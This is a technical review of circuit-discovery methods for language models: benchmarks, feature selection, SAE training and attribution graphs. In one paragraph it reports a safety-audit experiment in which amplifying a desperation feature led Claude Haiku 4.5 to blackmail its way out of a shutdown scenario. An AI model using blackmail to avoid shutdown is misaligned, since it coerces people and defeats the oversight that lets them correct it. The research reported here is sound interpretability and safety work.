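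Regression can also leave out a feature that the model uses. In our example, *a* and *b* always have the same value, so either predicts *y* perfectly. Coefficients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same error and the same penalty. If *b* were slightly noisier than *a*, the lasso would give *b* a coefficient of zero, even if the model used both or only *b*. An intervention could distinguish some of these cases, but more observations of the same kind would not.

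Yin and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing the regression as an approximation and warning against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects. Its results on planted circuits are good enough that researchers could use it to shortlist features in a large dictionary, then test those features by intervening. Yin and colleagues have not compared the regression with learned masks.

### The MIB benchmark

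Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same tasks, models and ablations. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt is paired with a fixed second prompt, which supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. A private test set guards against tuning a method to the public data.

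The benchmark accepts either a score for each component or a set of circuits of different sizes. It then computes CPR, the average faithfulness across sizes, and CMD, the average distance from perfect faithfulness. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges so that different types of component can be compared. Circuits made of whole nodes therefore do badly. With integrated gradients on IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.24 for nodes and 0.03 for edges.

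EAP-IG with integration along the input did best on average in the original comparison. Exact patching of edges had the lowest, and so best, CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random selection scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker result. They had to use fewer examples for exact patching, and it measures the effect of each edge separately, so its scores may not predict what happens when many edges are missing. A learned mask is optimized over all the edges together, but the one they tested was competitive rather than best.

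The averages also give a lot of weight to large circuits. Both measures integrate over the proportion of edges kept, from 0 to 1, so circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the range. Most circuits that people try to interpret have less than 1% of the edges, and circuits that small account for only 1% of the range. A method can therefore rank highly without being good at finding circuits of the size people usually interpret.

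### The shared task

In 2025 the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these results, and three teams entered the circuit track. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only the selection, in three ways.

Bootstrapping tests how stable the scores are by recomputing them on random resamples of the training data. Across ten resamples, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others. The bootstrap filter keeps an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lies clearly on one side of zero. This removes noise, but it may also remove an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

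Ranking edges by absolute value can select too many that oppose the right answer, so their second change is to reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute value. The best share differs between models and tasks, so it has to be tuned each time.

Finally, they replaced the greedy algorithm with an integer linear program, which searches over all permitted sets of edges at once. Each edge has a variable *x<sub>e</sub>* that is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. With *a<sub>e</sub>* as the edge's score, the program solves

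$$\max \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k$$

Further constraints require each node in the circuit, except the input and output, to have both an incoming and an outgoing edge.

On the public test sets, the combinations Nikankin and colleagues chose beat greedy selection in four of six settings on each measure, usually by small margins. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. In early experiments, the integer program achieved a much higher total score than the greedy algorithm, but its circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate. Another possible reason is that the program adds up the edges' scores, while each edge's actual effect depends on which other edges are present.

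The table gives some of the private test results that Arad and colleagues report, with CMD first (lower is better) and CPR second (higher is better). Mondorf and colleagues' ensemble averages the scores from three versions of EAP with those from Edge Pruning.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
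| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Ensemble | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |

Nikankin and colleagues' method did especially well on CMD, though not in every setting. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. The ensemble had the best CPR in all three of these settings. Its score of 2.43 means that its circuits, averaged over size, had more than twice the full model's logit difference. Such circuits do the task well, but they omit components that reduce the full model's performance.

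### How a size penalty treats a backup

Most of these methods minimise some version of

$$J(C) = D(C) + \lambda\,|C|$$

where *D(C)* measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, |*C*| is the circuit's size and *λ* is the price of each component. Adding a component *b* changes the total by

$$J(C \cup \{b\}) - J(C) = \lambda - \left[D(C) - D(C \cup \{b\})\right]$$

Including *b* improves the objective only if it reduces the mismatch by more than *λ*. If something in the circuit already does what *b* does, the reduction is close to zero and including *b* makes the objective worse. For an exact duplicate, lowering *λ* does not help. The smaller circuit scores better at any positive *λ*, and the two circuits tie at *λ* = 0, so the objective never favours the complete one.

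Each method discourages extra edges in a different way. ACDC uses the threshold *τ*, and CircuitLasso uses a penalty on the coefficients. Under a fixed limit of *k* edges, including a backup can mean leaving out an edge that could raise the score. Bian and colleagues explicitly define an ideal circuit as one that excludes "redundant components". By that definition, the backup name movers do not belong in the IOI circuit.

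DiscoGP's completeness term increases the loss if the circuit contains *a* but not *b*, because the complement can still produce the right answer through *b*. With a large enough *λ<sub>c</sub>*, including both gives a lower loss. But the term only tests the effect of removing the whole circuit, so it can miss the backup name movers for the same reason that the removal score can. Repeated DiscoGP runs on IOI can return subgraphs that share very few edges but all pass the same checks.

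## Features people can interpret and features the output depends on

Discovery methods usually select components by their effect on the target, but people usually label a learned feature by looking at the text that activates it. Such a label describes when the feature is active, but not what the model does with it. A feature with a clear description may therefore have no effect on the target. Features with large effects may also lack a clear description, so a circuit that keeps only readable features may omit parts the model needs, and a circuit selected only by effect may be one that nobody can explain.

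*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes the interpretation of SAE features as still largely correlational. A good label is also weak evidence that an SAE's features are the units the model computes with. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

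### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), members of Anthropic's interpretability team, published a simple example of the problem in *Circuits Updates* in May 2026. They asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and it answered "Green". Two of the cross-layer transcoder features active on this prompt, A and B, looked almost the same. Both responded to the word "green", mostly in code, and directly raised the logits of green-related words. They were active on the same token and in similar middle layers. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting feature A did not change the answer.

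The two features influenced different later features. Feature A connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as #6dbe5b. Feature B connected to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes saying "green". Goel and colleagues then asked for the hex value of green, and this time inhibiting feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Feature A therefore mattered for only one of the two questions, although its label would be the same in both circuits.

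To find these connections, Goel and colleagues used a measure called TWERA, which takes the weight linking two features and adjusts it for how often they are active together. They tested its value on 10 groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but only one changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score was the normalised rank of the right feature,

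$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual two kinds of information, Opus did only a little better than chance. Adding downstream features improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355. In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4, so the choice remained difficult. The test used only ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They also chose groups whose members looked alike, so the test does not measure how often ordinary labels mislead people.

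The same confusion can affect a safety audit. Goel and colleagues tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part, but strengthening one of the features made it resort to blackmail. Strengthening the others did not. Only that one feature connected to features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it.

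### Features that detect and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept, here by increasing a feature. For each feature, they first find the 20 tokens that its direction would promote if the model passed it straight to the output, a method called the logit lens. If *ℓ* is this list and *T* is the set of tokens that most strongly activate the feature, the input score is

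$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

A high score means that the feature responds to the same tokens that its direction points to. For the output score, they strongly increase the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of size *V*, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

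One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Moderate steering with it did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a sentence after "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

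Arad, Mueller and Belinkov sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and few scored highly on both measures. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. When the researchers discarded features with output scores below 0.9, the average number of related words in a generated passage rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Part of this increase follows from the method, because the output score and the count of related words use the same list of tokens.

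AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another model grades the text, is a more independent test. Filtering raised the average grade from 0.29 to 0.55 out of 2 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The paper's headline figure, a two- to threefold improvement, is larger because it compares the filtered features with the benchmark's earlier published scores, which were lower than those Arad, Mueller and Belinkov got without filtering. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter.

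The output score is useful for steering but would be a poor way to choose a whole circuit. Features in the middle layers usually scored low on both measures, but they may still pass information to later features without promoting any word directly. Feature B in the "green" example worked at least partly this way. A circuit containing only features with high output scores would show the last steps of the computation and omit much of what led to them.

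Readability is also a poor guide to which SAEs work best for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each on how well a language model could describe its features and how well the SAE worked for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more readable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved and its correlation with readability fell to about zero.

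*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly reports that the features that responded most selectively to a task variable were not the ones with the largest effects when ablated. Together, the interpreted features explained only a third of the activation's variance. The paper attributes large individual effects to features that the model has not encoded redundantly. If many features serve the same function, one of them may detect the variable very accurately but have little effect when ablated alone.

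Some papers use both kinds of information. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) generates one description of a feature from the text that activates it and another from its effect on the output, and finds that combining them gives more faithful descriptions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks SAE features by how closely their directions align with that of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. It then uses gradients and ablations to rank the features by their effect on behaviour. Researchers can compare the two rankings to avoid including a feature in a circuit merely because it aligns with the probe.

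### Are single-token features necessary?

Features that respond to one word and its variants have the clearest labels. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined 3.9 million SAE features from six models and tested the single-token ones by zero ablation, subtracting each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measuring the change in the logit of its token. For comparison, they ablated random features with similar activation strengths from the same SAE.

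Ablating single-token features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, but the effects were often small. About half of the features tested were for content nouns, and ablating one of these lowered its token's logit by an average of only 0.06. The change was more than 0.1 for 13% of them. Ablating features for numbers and digits had a larger effect, with an average drop of 0.52. A cutoff based on effect size could therefore discard many features with clear meanings.

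The result also depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, with one family of SAEs, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Across four combinations of model and SAE, ablations in early layers changed the output logit less but disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much. The choice of target may explain some of this. At the positions tested, the model has usually just processed the word, so the word's logit measures how strongly the model predicts that the same word will come next. A feature for "Paris" could help predict "France" two words later and show no effect on this measure.

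Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token could still be read from the same layer after the ablation. For SAEs in the LlamaScope family, the token's rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 96–98% of features, which suggests that other features carried the same information. For GemmaScope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62–71%. The two families were trained on different base models, which may cause part of the gap. But when Cho and colleagues matched features for the same tokens in two SAE families on the same Gemma models, the size of the effects still differed, and they suspect this is due to details of how each family was trained. Either way, a researcher who finds a feature unnecessary in one dictionary cannot assume that the same is true in another.

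### Selecting first and interpreting second

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (April 2026), Chen, He and Mesgarani build a pipeline that selects features by their effect on the output and only then tries to describe them, partly to reduce cost. About 4,200 features are active on a typical prompt in Llama-3.2-1B, and the authors estimate that describing and evaluating all of them would cost $98. Keeping 100 reduces this to at most $2.35.

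The pipeline uses cross-layer transcoders, and its basic score, feature attribution patching (FAP), applies attribution patching to a feature's writes to all layers at once. For feature *f* at token position *t*,

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\,W_f^{(s)}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_s(t)}$$

Here *Δa<sub>f</sub>(t)* is the difference between the feature's clean and corrupted activations, *W<sub>f</sub><sup>(s)</sup>* is the vector the feature writes at location *s*, and the last term is the sensitivity of the target *m* to the activation there. On each prompt, the method keeps the *K* features with the highest scores by absolute value. These features can differ between prompts, so the full set for a task is much larger than *K*. Across 2,000 prompts, the method kept about 4,400 different features for Llama.

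A second version, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders features near the cutoff. It first divides the candidates into a core of confident choices and a boundary group. For a boundary feature *b* and a core feature *c*, it calculates

$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = R(\{b,c\}) - R(\{b\}) - R(\{c\})$$

where *R* is how much of the behaviour a set of features restores. If *b* alone restores 0.05, *c* alone restores 0.40 and both together restore 0.60, the synergy is 0.15. The method takes the median over eight core partners and divides it by the partners' median individual effect. If the result is positive, it multiplies it by 3 and adds it to the boundary feature's original score, which it has already scaled relative to the core. Negative synergy counts as zero, so the procedure does not penalise a feature for duplicating another.

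Chen, He and Mesgarani compared five ways to select features, using IOI and the Python documentation task in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They tested budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 features per prompt. The table gives the IOI results for Llama at two of these budgets. Lower KL divergence is better. They measured faithfulness for only three of the methods.

| Method | Ranks features by | KL, 50 features | KL, 200 features | Faithfulness, 50 | Faithfulness, 200 |
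|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation magnitude | How active they are | 1.59 | 1.32 | – | – |
| Single-feature patching | Exact effect of changing each one | 1.26 | 1.22 | – | – |
| RelP, adapted to transcoders | Relevance propagation | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| FAP | Gradient-based effect | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| FAP-Synergy | FAP plus joint effects | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Ranking features by activation magnitude did worst, which again shows that a feature can be highly active without mattering to the task. Single-feature patching did well with 50 features but hardly improved as more were added. On an average prompt, only about 255 of Llama's features had a measurable effect when patched alone, and the ranking of the rest was essentially random.

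FAP-Synergy outperformed FAP only at small budgets. With 50 features, it matched the KL divergence that FAP reached with 75, but with 200 the two were equal. The best faithfulness was 0.30 with 50 features, 0.43 with 200 and 0.76 with 800. Chen, He and Mesgarani focus on budgets up to 200 in the main text because they think people have more trouble understanding circuits of 400 or more features, but even the best circuits with 200 features or fewer leave out more than half of the behaviour.

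They also measured how well a language model could describe the selected features, using three scores where higher is better. Clarity tests whether new text written from the description alone activates the feature. Purity tests whether the description separates real sentences that strongly activate the feature from those that do not. Responsiveness tests whether real sentences that fit the description reliably activate it. On the documentation task in Llama, FAP-Synergy scored 0.77 for clarity, 0.58 for purity and 0.65 for responsiveness with 50 features. With 100 features, they fell to 0.64, 0.40 and 0.49. Scores also fell for every other method in this comparison, in both models.

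These results suggest that the features with the largest effects are easier to describe than those ranked just below them. If so, enlarging a circuit to make it more complete will also, on average, make it harder to read. The comparison did not include randomly chosen features, so it does not show whether features relevant to the task are easier to describe than the rest of the dictionary.

A small budget can also remove features that are easy to describe. One feature in Llama detects the "and" between two people's names, as in "Arthur and Ruby". Both versions of FAP kept it with a budget of 100 and dropped it with a budget of 50. The smaller circuit therefore lacks a clue about how the model recognises that a sentence contains two candidates.

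### Training dictionaries on their downstream effect

Researchers can also train the dictionary to account for effects on the output. A standard SAE minimises the squared error of its reconstruction. Suppose one direction in the activation varies a lot but hardly affects the output, while another varies little but determines the answer. An SAE with limited capacity reduces its error most by learning the first direction, even though a circuit needs the second.

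Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a comparison of outputs. If *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of activation *x*, *f* contains the feature activations, and *ŷ* and *y* are the model's predictions with and without the SAE in place, the two training losses are

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1 \qquad L_{\text{end-to-end}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y},y) + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

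The second term in each loss encourages sparsity. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Inserting an end-to-end SAE in layer 6 of GPT-2 small caused less than 45% of the increase in prediction loss caused by inserting a standard SAE with the same number of active features. At equal loss, the standard SAE needed about 69 active features per token, compared with 28 for the end-to-end SAE. Many of the standard SAE's features therefore represented variation in the activations that had little effect on the predictions.

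However, end-to-end training does not require the model to reach its answer in the usual way. The SAE's output produced quite different activations in later layers, and training with another random seed gave quite different features. A circuit built from these features could match the model's predictions while describing a route that the original model does not take. Braun and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a penalty for differences in all later layers:

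$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2$$

Here *l* is the SAE's layer, *L* is the number of layers, and *â<sup>(k)</sup>* and *a<sup>(k)</sup>* are the activations in layer *k* with and without the SAE. This version needed about 37 features per token. Activations in later layers were much closer to the original ones, and the SAE's features were consistent across seeds. In automated tests, these features were at least as interpretable as standard ones, so selecting features for their effect on the output does not always make them harder to interpret.

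One objection is that training directly on a measure of quality makes that measure less trustworthy. Braun and colleagues reply that this training is reasonable because an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. Their argument is stronger for the version with the extra penalty, since the first version showed that matching the output alone is not enough.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and later work has mainly tried to reduce the compute it needs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the standard way until the last 25 million tokens, then used a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. This final stage closed 20–50% of the remaining gap in prediction loss, and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse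 Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and makes small changes to the model. This also improves predictions, but the resulting circuits would describe the altered model.

Karvonen argues that a smaller gap should help circuit analysis because less of the signal would pass through error nodes. But results on other tests were mixed. For one type of SAE, the extra training made it easier to isolate individual concepts but harder to remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier by ablating features. Removing such correlations is the main practical use that Marks and colleagues proposed for their feature circuits.

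### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

The procedure, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), is meant for cases where a classifier has learned to rely on the wrong information and no labelled data are available to separate it from the right information.

1. Find a circuit of learned features that explains the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
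3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still disabled.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it affected, and judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

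| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group's accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50% on gender means that the classifier's answers no longer indicate gender. SHIFT came close to this, and with retraining it nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. To check the human judgements, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features in the circuit with the largest effects on gender accuracy, and ablated those instead. Accuracy on profession was the same as with SHIFT, but the worst group's accuracy was lower, at 62.9%. People's decisions about relevance therefore worked at least as well as a selection based on labels they had not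 seen. Marks and colleagues could not apply SHIFT to neurons, because almost none were readable enough to judge.

SHIFT depends on a feature's description matching its function. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that if profession and gender are strongly correlated in the data used to train an SAE, the SAE's features may behave differently on data without that correlation. In the biography experiment, the test set lacked this correlation and the edits still worked. But the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of unwanted information, so anyone who wanted to rely on the same edits elsewhere would need to repeat the test first.

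### How much should a circuit include that nobody can read?

One objection to selecting features for readability is that the model's predictions may depend on parts people can't interpret. The agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues found relied heavily on error nodes, which nobody could interpret, and the version small enough to label by hand left out most of the behaviour. The PIE results also support this objection, since most of the behaviour was recovered only at budgets that Chen, He and Mesgarani consider too large for people to follow. On this view, leaving out a feature because it has no good description misrepresents the model, even if it makes the diagram easier to follow.

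The counterargument is that a circuit nobody can interpret explains little. A set of 800 features may reproduce an answer without showing why the model gave it. Some interventions also require features that people can interpret. In SHIFT, a person had to recognise which features carried gender before removing them. The size of their effects would not have been enough to identify them, because features relevant to profession had large effects too.

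Each reply is right for a different use. Someone removing a known bias can ignore unreadable features if the edited model passes a test on new data. Someone trying to show that a model has no hidden reason for an answer cannot, because an unreadable feature could carry that reason. It therefore makes sense to select features by effect first, as PIE does, and to report separately how much of the behaviour depends on features with good descriptions.

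The descriptions also need testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends three checks before treating an SAE feature as a meaningful unit. Ablating the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, the feature alone should be enough to represent the concept, and its effect should match that concept rather than a neighbouring one. The survey notes that a feature can fail the first check because other features express the same concept. Feature A in the "green" example would fail that check on the question about grass because its effect concerns hex codes, which only a second prompt revealed.

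## Attribution graphs: how features are selected and how coverage is measured

An attribution graph shows how learned features led a model to its output on one prompt. Like PIE, the method selects features by their estimated effect on the output before anyone interprets them. It also keeps error nodes in the graph, so researchers can estimate how much the features fail to explain. Ameisen and colleagues introduced this version of the method in 2025. One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

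### Training the transcoder

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). If *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, the feature activations *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* and the reconstructed MLP output *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

JumpReLU returns zero for any input below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. The encoder weights *W*<sub>enc</sub> determine what a feature responds to, and the decoder weights *W*<sub>dec</sub> determine what it writes to each later layer. Training minimises

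$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where *y<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the real MLP output, and *λ* and *c* are constants. The tanh function rises at first and then levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features.

The first selection of features therefore happens in the dictionary, before tracing starts. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

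### The local replacement model

Errors accumulate when the CLT replaces every MLP, which is one reason the resulting model often predicts a different token from the original. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model in which these errors cannot accumulate.

1. Replace the MLPs with the CLT's features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation at their values from that run.
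3. At every layer and token position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

The third step adds the differences needed to make every activation and logit match the original model's on this prompt. Each difference becomes an error node, which sends input to later nodes but receives none.

The graph also has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, for each feature active at each position, and for the most likely next tokens. These output nodes cover 95% of the probability the model assigns to next tokens, up to ten tokens. The cases in the paper needed fewer than three.

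### Edge weights

With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's preactivation (the input to its JumpReLU) is a linear function of the nodes before it. The edge from source feature *s* to target *t* has the weight

$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t} \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation, *ℓ<sub>s</sub>* and *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* are the layers of the two features, and *J* describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry a vector from layer *ℓ* to the target. We call *w* a virtual weight because the original model doesn't store it. For example, a source with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the target's preactivation.

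The edges into a feature, including those from error nodes, add up to its preactivation, so the graph satisfies a form of what attribution theory calls completeness. In the "DAG" graph, one feature promotes "DA" inside acronyms. Its two strongest inputs are features for "digital" and "analytics", at 0.098 and 0.083, and the third strongest is an error node, at 0.071.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds these graphs with cross-layer or per-layer transcoders. One backward pass from a target node gives the weights of all its incoming edges. These weights are exact once the nonlinear parts are fixed, whereas attribution patching only approximates the effect of a change. The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters and is also available through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features.

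By default, the graph traces the logits of the most likely tokens, but users can instead choose the difference between two logits, which Wang and colleagues used for IOI.

### Adding up the paths

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure each feature's influence on the output along every path, because ranking features by their direct edges to the output would miss those that act through other features. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and then divide the weights of each node's incoming edges by their sum. In the resulting matrix *A*, the entry for target *t* and source *s* is the share of *t*'s input that comes from *s*.

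Multiplying *A* by itself gives the strengths of all two-edge paths, *A*³ gives those of three-edge paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The closed form works because multiplying *I + A + A*² + … by *I − A* cancels everything except *I*. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of *B*. If there are several output nodes, the method averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

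Suppose the output takes 0.7 of its input from one feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature takes 0.6 of its own input from the prompt and 0.4 from a second error node. Then the influences on the output are:

| Node | Path to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Direct | 0.70 |
| Prompt | Through the feature | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| First error node | Direct | 0.30 |
| Second error node | Through the feature | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

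Taking absolute values keeps features that oppose the answer, but it can exaggerate inputs that cancel out. If a node receives +5 from one feature and −4 from another, their shares are 0.56 and 0.44, although together they contribute only 1. Still, influence predicted the effects of ablating features better than either their activations or their direct edges did.

### Which features stay in the graph

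The pruning rule keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input multiplied by that node's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the two thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

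A graph that keeps 80% of the influence does not necessarily explain 80% of the output. In the small example, the influences add up to 1.7, because the path from the prompt through the feature counts toward both nodes. Longer paths count toward more nodes, so they make up a larger share of the total.

The same threshold can also produce graphs of very different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied an 80% threshold to a diffusion model that processes image and text in separate streams. Graphs for text features were smaller than those for image features before pruning but larger afterward. Influence was spread more evenly among the text features, so it took more of them to reach 80%.

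Long prompts require another selection step because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same limit, on the grounds that the remaining features are unlikely to be important. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues repeatedly trace back from the most influential nodes found so far. They treat nodes not yet traced as errors when estimating influence.

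In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduce the number of nodes by describing each turn of a conversation with one set of features instead of one set per token. Their graph of a 14-turn conversation still had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning at the usual thresholds left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which they picked a smaller subgraph by hand.

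Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a sparser dictionary. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2, in a joint study by five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Combining the two gave the best results. They recommend training a dictionary with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to that size. Lowering the pruning threshold can restore pruned features, but not features the dictionary never learned.

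### The completeness and replacement scores

Two scores estimate how much of a graph's influence the features account for. The replacement score follows every path back to where it starts, and measures the share of influence that starts in the prompt rather than in an error node:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence of prompt nodes}}{\text{influence of prompt nodes} + \text{influence of error nodes}}$$

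The graph completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature or output node *t*, let *ε<sub>t</sub>* be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes, and let *i<sub>t</sub>* be its influence, which for an output node is the token's probability. The score is the weighted average

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t i_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t i_t}$$

In the small example, where the output has a weight of 1, the scores are

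$$\text{replacement} = \frac{0.42}{0.42 + 0.58} = 0.42 \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.66$$

The completeness score is higher because it counts the whole edge from the feature to the output as explained, even though 40% of the feature's input comes from an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two graphs of the same prompt, which the model completes with "telephone". Each dictionary had 10 million features.

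| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

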